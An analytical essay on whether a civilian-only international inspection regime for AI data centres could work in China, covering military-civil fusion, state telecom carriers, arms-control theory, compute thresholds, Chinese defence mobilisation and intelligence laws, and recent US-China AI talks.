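# Military-civil fusion, China's state telecom computing and the inspection of civilian AI sites

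## What a civilian-only inspection is, and who owns the computers

Under a civilian-only inspection regime, states open their civilian data centres to outside inspectors and keep their military ones closed. This is an obvious form for an international agreement on artificial intelligence, because governments could keep their military computing secret. No such agreement exists. Whether one could work in China depends as much on how data centres are housed, leased and connected as on diplomacy. Three state-owned telecom operators hold much of the country's computing, the state asks civilian industry to serve the armed forces, and planners are joining the data centres into one national network.

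In a hypothetical case, an inspector visits a data centre that one of these operators runs outside a western Chinese city. It is a declared site, which means China has listed it under the agreement and opened it to inspection. It has six halls. A bank rents the first and a video platform rents the second. An AI start-up has put its own machines in the third. The operator has filled the fourth and fifth with accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, and sells time on them by the hour. The manager says that the sixth hall does government work and that the inspector cannot enter it.

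The sixth hall may process footage from a city's traffic cameras, or an institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, may rent it. An inspector can't tell which from the corridor. The fourth and fifth halls are not much simpler, since a university laboratory that buys time there may be working on a PLA contract, and the manager may not know. The inspector may see military secrets if she insists on entering the sixth hall, but if she agrees to stay out, anyone who wanted to cheat would put the forbidden work there.

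### What the inspector would look for

MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart covers the three kinds of check that come up most often. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the most powerful AI, so it has a stake in verification being possible.) Inspectors could count the accelerators and look for tampering. They could check that nobody is using them for a very large training run, the long computation that produces a model. They could also confirm that a model has been through agreed safety tests and that the tested model is the one its developer uses.

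Counting chips matters because the count puts a ceiling on the training. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Suppose an agreement forbids runs above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that the European Union's AI Act uses for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. Suppose too that an accelerator manages 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice, which is about right for an Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. Then:

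10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or roughly 290,000 accelerator-days.

Ten thousand accelerators would finish that work in 29 days, and two thousand would take about 145. So if the closed sixth hall holds two thousand, its tenant could finish a forbidden run in under five months, and even a perfect count of the accelerators in the other five halls would not reveal it.

Inspectors also can't tell from a count alone what the chips are doing. Most accelerators that run finished models for users can also train new ones, so inspectors need to check an operator's claim that a hall only runs finished models. MIRI lists some ways to do this: the data centre keeps logs for later audit, inspectors re-run a sample of jobs on machines that both sides trust, or they infer the type of job from its electricity use and network traffic. The last method is attractive because nobody has to read the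 customer's code, the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But it is also the easiest to fool, and MIRI concedes that indirect methods are hard to make robust against a determined cheat.

### Why a state would want its military left out

The most obvious reason is that an inspector from a rival state is hard to tell apart from a spy. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines who did the inspecting under 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties relied on an institution's inspectors in about 47% of cases. The sample is small, but if the United States and China made a bilateral agreement that followed this pattern, an inspector in China would work for the American government. Inside a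 military hall, she could learn how many accelerators the PLA has there, how it guards them and perhaps what it uses them for.

Some of this applies to civilian sites too. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, so a full count of Chinese accelerators would show the US government how well the restrictions are working. The Chinese government might well consider that number secret, even at a data center that holds bank records.

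Governments may also want no limits on military AI at all, no matter who checks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US broadcaster Voice of America that the PLA has sought to use AI to speed up military decisions and so act faster than its adversaries (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). An army that expects such an advantage is unlikely to accept a limit on it voluntarily. Exempting the military avoids the subject and makes the rest of an agreement easier to sign.

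Inspecting civilian sites and exempting defence both have precedents. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants that make no weapons, though the treaty also covers military stocks. The EU AI Act of 2024 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention of the same year excludes matters of national defence.

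The EU law excludes a system only if its purpose is "exclusively" military, whoever owns it, so a system with both military and civilian purposes is still covered. This rule is sensible for a regulator assessing a particular product, but it helps much less with a room of machines that do civilian work in the morning and military work in the afternoon. Neither text sends foreign inspectors into data centres, so neither had to cover this case.

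Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this makes AI structurally harder to inspect than chemistry, since sarin has no civilian use but the same cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The contrast is slightly overstated, because chemical inspectors also deal with ingredients that have ordinary industrial uses. But making a nerve agent requires particular vessels and feedstocks that leave traces, while an accelerator looks the same whatever it has computed.

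### The policy, the carriers and the network

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian industry, research and infrastructure serve the military, and vice versa. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, China's leaders believe that closer work between the defence and civilian sectors will let the PLA match and eventually surpass American military capabilities. The policy doesn't prove that any particular site does military work, but it makes a civilian label weaker evidence that the work there is civilian.

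The state carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, provide phone and broadband service. They also run data centres and clouds, where ownership of the computers depends on what the customer rents. When a customer rents space, the carrier owns the building, the power supply and the cables, and the customer owns the machines. When a customer rents computing time, the carrier owns the machines as well, and the customer owns only the job and its data. Both arrangements can exist in adjacent rooms of the same building. The central government controls all three companies, so it can order a carrier to admit inspectors, but it can also order one to take in a military tenant.

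China launched the East Data West Computing programme in 2022 to build eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters, and to send work to them from the crowded east. The planned national computing network would link these and other data centres so that operators can schedule jobs across all of them. If a customer in Shanghai submitted a job, they might not know which province it ran in, and an inspector there might not know whose job it was.

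Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets. In the sixth hall, the carrier might switch off the screens and cover the equipment before the inspector walks through, or let her open any three of the forty racks. Arms control treaties have used such arrangements for decades. In AI, they would have to protect the computation, which contains most of the secret and can't be hidden by covering the equipment.

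### Seven levels at which to separate the two

The question of whether China's civilian computing can be separated from its military computing is too broad to answer. Here, something is separable if inspectors can examine it without exposing military work and without missing forbidden work. Keeping the sixth hall closed exposes no military work, but inspectors would miss any forbidden work inside. Opening every door would let them find that work but would also expose military work.

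The answer can also differ from one level to the next.

| Level | Where the line would run |
|---|---|
| Company | Between firms that take military work and firms that don't |
| Site | Between one fenced data centre and another |
| Hall | Between rooms in the same building |
| Cluster | Between groups of accelerators that fast cables join into one machine |
| Workload | Between individual computing jobs, such as training a model or running one for users |
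| Staff | Between people who serve military customers and people who don't |
| Peacetime and wartime | Between what a site does now and what it would do in a war |

The company is the level at which governments draw up blacklists, and it's a poor guide for an inspector. CSET found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one AI-related PLA contract in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 that had won two or more, close to three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership. If one military contract made everything a firm owns off limits, an agreement would lose a great many civilian computers. If no contract ever did, the exemption would protect very little. (CSET also says it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused this pattern, so the numbers show that the mixing exists without showing that the policy works.)

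A site is easier because it has a fence. A data centre on an army base with only army users can go on the exempt list. At a shared site, the exemption must cover only an exempt area, the part that inspectors may not enter because military work is done there. Halls are a natural boundary for this area, since commercial customers such as banks already want their own locked rooms. But halls in one building may share a power feed and network links, so a meter at the front gate would also pick up activity in the exempt hall.

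Clusters matter because large training runs need very fast links between chips. An inspector who could confirm that no such links connect the exempt hall to the rest would at least know how large a cluster might be hidden there. Cheats could still split one run across several smaller data centres, which MIRI expects them to try once inspectors start watching the big ones.

The workload is the level that best fits how a cloud operates, but it is also the level where the two conditions directly conflict. Jobs from a hospital and a weapons laboratory can run on the same accelerators within an hour of each other, separated only by software and the customer's account. To tell forbidden jobs from permitted ones, the inspector has to learn something about each job, but a military customer wants to hide what its jobs contain.

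The last two levels, staff and wartime use, can tie a hall to the military even if it is civilian on all the others. MIRI suggests whistleblower programmes and pre-arranged interviews with insiders, and both would be valuable at a shared site. But if the technician who looks after the wholly civilian fifth hall also looks after the sixth, China has a reason to keep her away from foreign interviewers. A hall could also be wholly civilian on the day of every visit and still have a place in a mobilisation plan. That hardly matters for a limit on training today, but it may matter a lot to a general deciding whether to let foreigners learn the hall's layout.

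Mixing military and civilian work at one level therefore doesn't show whether they are mixed at the others. A carrier with military customers may still own a site that serves none of them, so even if China Telecom works with the PLA, it doesn't follow that nobody can inspect it. Nor does a lock on a hall door show that the computing jobs inside are kept separate from those elsewhere.

### Where the talks stand

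American and Chinese diplomats have not come close to addressing these questions. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI on 14 May 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Two years later, after President Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry confirmed that he and President Xi had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. A round followed in September 2026 as part of the regular trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

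Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House statement uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while Beijing's says AI. The American text sets the next exchange "by" November 2026 and the Chinese text "in" November (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed to a more serious gap: it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

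Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described part of the agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. Exchanging testing methods could one day help inspectors, who would need agreed tests, but it doesn't give anyone access to a data centre.

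Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Civilian-only inspections would be no use for monitoring it, because they would not cover military decisions.

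UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from a Taiwanese news site, gives 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next round. It names Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng as the leaders of the September round and places the preparations within the trade talks. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published on 24 November, before that round, proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A channel run by trade and finance officials is a reasonable place for that discussion, but an odd one for negotiating which halls the PLA may keep closed to inspectors. A serious inspection agreement would presumably need the defence ministries to take part.

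Neither the United States nor China shows much interest in a civilian-only inspection. According to VOA, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. On the Chinese side, a commentator summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China favours exchanges on incident reporting and model evaluation methods, but says China would not accept compliance frameworks that the United States defines by itself. She also warns against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to treat civilian AI as a security matter. That objection would apply with some force to an American inspector in a carrier's data centre, although she is arguing against one-sided rules and leaves room for reciprocal ones. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

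## Why mixed civilian and military use hinders arms control, in theory

Two rivals that agreed to limit an arms race could both save money without either falling behind, yet they rarely agree. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors learn too much. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles may also find out what other weapons are there and how best to attack it. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

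An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that they deter it, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement is that inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns to attack or arm itself than keep the agreement. More access improves transparency but reduces security, and sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

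### The trade-off in numbers

Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, cheating doesn't pay if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

The right-hand side is what the cheat expects to gain. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what the cheat expects to lose. S is the total value the agreement creates, which is the most the other state can withhold as punishment. The cheat loses S if the weapon appears, with probability λ, or if the effort hasn't succeeded yet but monitoring detects it, with probability (1 − λ)τ, where τ is the chance of detection.

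Suppose that China could train a forbidden model in the closed hall of the six-hall data centre. The numbers here are invented. Let λ be 0.2, G 70, k 2 and S 20. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 70 − 2 = 12, and the expected loss is 4 + 16τ, so inspectors need at least a 50% chance of detecting the effort. Suppose also that the United States would break the agreement if it learned secrets worth more than 10.

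| What the inspecting state may do | Chance of detection | Value of secrets learned |
|---|---|---|
| Watch by satellite | 15% | 0 |
| Count accelerators in the five open halls | 35% | 4 |
| Walk through the sixth hall as well | 60% | 14 |
| Examine every machine and job | 95% | 40 |

None of these options works. Satellites and partial counts detect too little, while entering the sixth hall reveals too much.

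Fairly small changes could save the agreement. If the PLA institute moved out of the sixth hall, a walk through the hall might reveal secrets worth only 5, and the 60% chance of detection would be enough. However, the institute could take the forbidden work with it. The forbidden model might also be less useful than feared. If G were 40, the expected gain from cheating would be 6, and a 12.5% chance of detection would be enough. Satellites could provide that without inspectors.

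Coe and Vaynman call an agreement without inspectors a closed deal and one that admits them an open deal. They show that, in their model, if inspections revealed no useful secrets, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

The argument has been tested on three arms races, including the one between the United States and Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, so it had a lot to gain from proving it. But the security service that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to need inspecting. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to such sites, and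 senior American officials wrongly concluded that it was hiding weapons. An inspector facing a locked hall in a Chinese data centre could easily make the same mistake of treating secrecy as proof of a violation.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or ground forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

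Cold War talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in the 1970s after satellites had improved. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, by contrast, needed inspectors, and it became possible once negotiators gave up on inspections anywhere at any time.

Coe and Vaynman estimate that the three races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. But they are still only three cases, and other things changed along with the inspections. Before the 1987 treaty, for example, Soviet leaders had come to suspect that their generals were using secrecy to hide incompetence. Coe and Vaynman count this as a new assessment of the trade-off. It also means that the trade-off depends on leaders' beliefs, which outsiders can rarely measure in advance.

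One of their examples resembles civilian-only inspection. The nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, on their account, none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. They defend this gap by arguing that Iran might have found full access too dangerous and that partial access may be good enough. But the defence works because a bomb needs fissile material, which comes from a few large plants that inspectors can watch. An army needs only accelerators to train a model, and it can put them at exempt military sites.

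### Telling uses apart

The trade-off is much worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the variation with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly states can convert it from civilian to military use. They judge integration by the technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit.

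Inspectors have to see more when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and if the technology is widely used, they also learn more than they came to check. For example, an inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones also learns how many military drones it could make in a war, and perhaps some trade secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
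| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles (2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970) | Inspections reveal a lot, but states can restrict them (16 cases, including warships and aircraft) |
| Hard to tell apart | Inspectors must see a lot, but there is little else to reveal (6 cases, including nuclear technology) | The "dead zone", where both problems are severe (5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons) |

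Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. They found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

Satellites went from the best category for arms control to the worst. In the 1960s, they did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence was confident that it could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could therefore ban strategic weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the 1980s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and shipping companies relied on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that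 the Shuttle wasn't a weapon.

States can agree on arms control even when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, as they did with nuclear technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but states accepted inspectors because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their military.

Vaynman and Volpe predict "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control AI, but only in their conclusion. The 24 technologies they studied are weapons and the platforms that carry them. They deliberately left out components such as microprocessors, a category that includes AI accelerators. They expect that most of the excluded technologies would fall in the dead zone, and note that no international agreement limits them, but they also say that states had little to gain from limiting them. Their claim about AI is therefore a forecast from a theory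 that did well on other cases, only five of which were in the dead zone.

### Accelerators and moving jobs

The forecast is still reasonable. Accelerators give no outward sign of their use, and the worst problem is how quickly they can be converted. An aircraft factory needed time to retool for bombers, and a spy might notice, but a cluster can switch from civilian to military work by loading a different job.

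Because the national computing network would move jobs between provinces, a visit to one site would show little about where military work takes place. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) assumes that splitting one training run across several data centres reduces efficiency only slightly. Inspectors would then have to work out whether computing at different places and times belonged to the same model, which would require access to more sites, each with its own secrets. A central scheduler might help by recording where every job ran, but only if China shared the record and inspectors could trust it.

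In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies both theories to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor large training runs. He points out that someone checking such a run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work, all of which would be valuable secrets.

As a remedy, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the full version of the paper that MIRI summarised, proposes keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, where inspections would be harder and could expose more secrets. This would help with a data centre on an army base, but it would do less about the PLA renting a hall in a commercial data centre unless the rule also covered tenants.

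### Rules about purpose and rules about size

Whether inspectors need to know what a job is for depends on what the agreement forbids. The argument so far rests on the assumption that they do.

An agreement that barred civilian data centres from training models for the armed forces would be hard to verify, because it would restrict the purpose of the work. Inspectors would have to identify the real customer and find out what the customer meant to do with the model. Even reading all the code might not settle this, since a model that recognises vehicles in satellite images could count lorries or tanks. *Verification for International AI Governance* excludes agreements that are solely about intentions, on the grounds that nobody can verify them.

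Now suppose instead that nobody may use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model without declaring it. This is a rule about size. Inspectors need to know how many accelerators there are, how long they ran and which jobs belong together, but it makes no difference whether the customer is a hospital or a weapons laboratory. If they could confirm that the sixth hall held no more than 200 accelerators, each managing 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, then in a year the hall could do at most:

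200 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a quarter of the limit, so the hall would need four years to exceed it by itself. Inspectors could skip inspecting its jobs and focus on whether it was contributing to a larger run elsewhere.

Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that their model doesn't cover rules that restrict military and civilian uses alike. Their example is that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that nobody had to distinguish military ones from civilian ones. Violations would have been easier to spot, but the ban would have done enormous damage to the civilian economy. A limit on the largest AI training runs would do far less damage, since most users never come near it. It would still restrict civilian developers, who have done most of the work at the frontier of AI, in order to limit armies.

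The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, so treating it as a weapon to count and cap is a category error. This is a good objection to counting "AI", but the institute's list of what the two countries are competing over includes computing power, which inspectors can count. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baker argued in 2023 that verification might be manageable if it concentrates on hardware and if governments prepare the methods and institutions early.

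*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses both theories. It expects arms control for AI in general to fail, for Vaynman and Volpe's reasons, but is more optimistic about limits on projects to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Such a project would need the very largest data centres, and no economy would yet depend on the result. The paper notes in a footnote that more efficient training, or training spread across many sites, could change this. These projects may also be hard to tell apart from commercial ones, because a company training its next commercial model may need just as large a data centre. Inspectors could recognise the size of a training run, but not whether its aim was to build superintelligence.

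A rule about size makes cheating easier to detect but doesn't remove the secrecy problem. China may regard the number of accelerators as secret, and inspectors still need a way to establish the most that the exempt area could contain. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the rule arguably moves AI computing out of the dead zone and closer to warships and aircraft, where states have reached agreements by restricting inspections or relying on their own intelligence. The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing unilaterally. If this worked well enough, it could support a closed deal. Satellite images can show a large new data centre, but it would probably be hard to tell from them whether a sixth hall held two thousand accelerators or two thousand ordinary servers.

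Size is also an imperfect measure of danger. Daley notes that better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of training, and that reasoning models can become more capable by computing for longer in use, without a new training run. A small model trained for a weapon would stay legal under a size limit.

### How much doubt is acceptable

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing secrets, but Daley is less sure. He wants monitoring to have what he calls filterability, which means that it separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what was collected, kept and passed on. He says it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state.

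Better inspection tools could even make an agreement harder to reach, because software that is better at spotting a forbidden run may also be better at extracting secrets from harmless-looking records. A government worried about this hands over less data. Its rival then becomes more suspicious and asks for more access, which worries the first government further.

No formula determines how many inspections are enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

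The theories also assume that both sides have something to gain. Vaynman and Volpe hold politics constant to isolate the effect of technology. Daley assumes that both countries value a warning of what the other is doing, but accepts that a country expecting a lasting lead in AI would have little reason to give one. Even if both governments were willing, the trade-off could be mild at a carrier site with no military tenants and too severe to accept at one where a PLA institute shares the building. Only evidence about Chinese data centres can show how common each kind of site is.

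## What Chinese law and state plans say

Chinese law gives the state several ways to put a carrier's data centre at the army's disposal. Some apply only in war or something close to it, and others apply in peacetime. A government can hold such powers for decades without using them. China's secrecy laws also limit what the manager of the hypothetical six-hall data centre may show a foreign inspector.

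### From integration to fusion to a quieter phrase

The policy predates the name "military-civil fusion". When Deng Xiaoping took charge in 1978, China had a huge arms industry that did little for the rest of the economy. His government told arms factories to make civilian goods as well, and they produced motorcycles and refrigerators. Officials called this civil-military integration (*junmin jiehe*).

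In 2007 Hu Jintao told the Communist Party's congress that China should follow a path of military-civil "fusion" (*junmin ronghe*). By then civilian companies had electronics and software that the army wanted. Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 the Party's Politburo created a central commission to run it, with Xi as chairman. Some American accounts credit him with the whole idea, which Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai treat as a misconception in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021). (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a think tank in Washington.)

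The State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan in July 2017 that includes a passage on military-civil fusion. The passage calls for civilian research groups to join major defence AI projects, for common technical standards, and for shared research platforms. The shared platforms are the closest it comes to a shared data centre. The plan has no penalties, so a carrier that ignored it would not break the law.

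Officials now use the word "fusion" less in public. Xi's report to the 2017 Party congress named military-civil fusion as a strategy and also used the phrase "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". His 2022 report kept only the latter phrase. The revised National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since 1 October 2026, follows the newer usage. Article 4 commits the state to strengthening the integrated system, according to the text published by the Communist Party website 党建网 in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). The term military-civil fusion does not appear in any of the 80 articles of an earlier draft, reproduced in NPC Observer's *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026).

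Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* treats the longer phrase as the current frame for joining economic development to defence. The old term had also become a liability. CNAS recounts that officials in the first Trump administration used it to justify a broad range of policies, and a Chinese company that boasted of its part in fusion risked trouble in Washington. Both explanations may be right, and neither implies that the policy has weakened. But the change makes the policy harder to follow, because a researcher who searches local plans for the old phrase will now miss things.

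### Taking over a hall in an emergency

Three laws would let the state use a carrier's building or machines whether or not the carrier agreed.

| Law | What triggers it | Who gives the order | What the owner must do | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Defence Law (1997) | A threat to sovereignty, unity, territory, security or development interests | The legislature's Standing Committee, then the president | Give up equipment, premises or other property in return for compensation | 2020: added development interests and gave the State Council a larger role |
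| National Defence Mobilisation Law (2010) | The same threats | The same, or the State Council and the Central Military Commission if the threat is direct and urgent | Prepare in peacetime and give up resources after mobilisation begins | 2026: added development interests, data and emerging fields |
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | An intelligence task | State security, police or military intelligence agencies | Assist, and provide premises if the agency needs them | 2018: minor changes |

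The mobilisation law has the most detail. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) translates its new definition of mobilisation, which includes ensuring "a rapid transition between peacetime and wartime". "Development interests" is a broad enough ground for action that a naval blockade would presumably qualify, and a chip embargo might too on a generous reading.

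Normally the Standing Committee decides on mobilisation and the president then issues the order, so the outside world would know. In urgent cases, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, may take the necessary measures before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it as they do so. The published text does not require them to tell anyone else.

An air force unit that wanted the accelerators in the fourth hall after a mobilisation order couldn't just send soldiers to take them. *China's National Defense Mobilization System* (Thorne, 2024) describes the procedure under the old law. The unit's request goes to its theatre command, one of the PLA's regional headquarters, and then to a provincial mobilisation commission of officers and civilian officials. The local government issues the order to the owner. The April 2026 draft allows requisition only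 if stockpiles can't meet the need in time. The government has to record what it takes and give the owner a receipt. It later returns the property in its original working state and pays for direct losses. If a company refuses, it gets an order to comply, and the government may then compel it and fine it.

The draft exempts homes, household necessities and the essentials of nurseries and care homes. It does not exempt data centres, even those that hold hospital records. It defines civilian resources as things that organisations or individuals own or use, so it covers the start-up's machines in the third hall as well as the carrier's own in the fourth.

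The adopted law may go further than the draft. The draft's chapter on civilian resources covers requisition, which in Chinese law means temporary use. In the adopted law, the chapter's heading adds expropriation, which means taking ownership. The National Defence Law already allowed both, so the addition may just make the two laws consistent.

The government might not need to requisition accelerators to use them for military work. Article 71 of the draft lets it impose controls on telecommunications and information networks wherever mobilisation is under way, and an order to run military jobs first would be enough. On a network that schedules work across provinces, such an order could take effect very quickly. *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), by Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, notes that the adopted version requires special measures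 to be necessary, reasonable and timely. This limits the government somewhat, although the officials who order the measures will also judge whether they meet the requirement.

This remains largely untested, because China does not appear to have issued a mobilisation order under the law since it took effect in 2010. In 2021, a professor and a student at the PLA's Army Command College complained that the law left the details of requisition undefined and that its punishments for obstruction needed improvement, according to Thorne. The legislature has since revised the law, but nobody outside the government can tell how fast a carrier would hand over a data hall.

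### What the state can ask for in peacetime

The mobilisation law also imposes duties before any emergency, including on construction. Under the April draft, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, works with departments of the Central Military Commission to list projects and products that matter to defence. The PLA states what it needs from each listed project. Civilian officials must consult the military when they plan and approve the project, and the builder must meet defence standards or risk a fine.

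The draft does not specify which kinds of building are on the list. The NDRC could easily add data centres, since it also helped to design the East Data West Computing programme. According to Newspim, a South Korean news agency citing Hong Kong's *Ming Pao*, the NDRC now has a department that works solely on defence mobilisation. The same agency therefore works on both the computing hubs and planning for war. This makes it plausible that some hubs follow defence requirements, but it isn't evidence that any do.

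There is better evidence from transport, where a separate law on defence requirements took effect in 2017. The state does put defence requirements into civilian infrastructure, but unevenly. Thorne cites 43 projects to build military requirements into international cargo airports, although he could not find out what they involved. In 2018 an officer at a PLA logistics centre told reporters that such requirements now went directly into construction plans. Yet in March 2024 participants at a National Defence University forum were still unhappy about how vaguely the rules divided responsibility for roads, bridges and ports.

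Even if a data centre did follow defence requirements, an inspector would have trouble interpreting what she saw. The requirements might include extra generators or a spare fibre line to a military exchange, but she could find both in a hall that had never run a military job.

The draft also requires telecom and network-security companies to perform defence service, and to form and train specialist teams for it in peacetime. According to Datenna, Article 60 of the adopted law contains the same duty. If the three carriers comply, each has employees with wartime jobs, so an agreement that exempted every company with such employees would exempt China's entire state telecom industry.

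The PLA can also sometimes take civilian property without a mobilisation order. The draft lets it requisition resources for exercises, under rules that the State Council and the Central Military Commission set. A data centre could therefore host military work for a fortnight and return to wholly civilian use before the next inspection.

The National Intelligence Law is probably the broadest of these powers in peacetime. Article 7, which Western governments quote most often, obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 17, which is more relevant to data centres, lets intelligence officers use or requisition an organisation's premises and communications equipment, and install their own equipment if necessary. They must later return what they took and compensate the organisation for any losses. Military intelligence agencies can also use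 this power, and they don't need a war or a vote to do so. The law would therefore allow one to take over a room in a carrier's building in peacetime. The law doesn't show whether this has ever happened, and an intelligence agency would be unlikely to disclose it.

### The register of useful things

Local governments survey "national defence potential", meaning the civilian resources that the state could mobilise, so that officials know where to find anything they need to requisition. Thorne describes annual and monthly surveys, plus extra ones as needed. Officials collect figures from companies, public institutions and government departments, and compile reports for military commanders on what is available and in what condition.

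A 2021 index lists more than 4,000 types of resource in nine classes. One class covers emerging fields and includes AI resources and "network space resources", which Thorne explains as cyberspace and communications. Another has a heading for internet and information service companies. Thorne's list gives no detail below these headings, and none of them is "data centre". The index is broad enough to include psychological counsellors and embassies, so the surveys probably also count data centres that house AI accelerators, though the headings alone don't prove it.

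The surveys have often been poor. Chinese military media have complained of officials who treat them as a formality, and of organisations that hide information to protect their own interests. Commanders commonly received something other than what they had asked for. The army began annual audits in 2018, and a later audit reported great improvement, though this was a self-assessment by the system.

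The 2026 law brings the surveys into the government's regular statistical system and requires continuous updates. In China Military Online's *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (2026), Xu Kui, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University, says the revision adds a legal duty for survey respondents to supply information. The April draft backs this duty with fines. Legislators seldom add penalties where everyone already complies, so some companies were presumably still withholding information.

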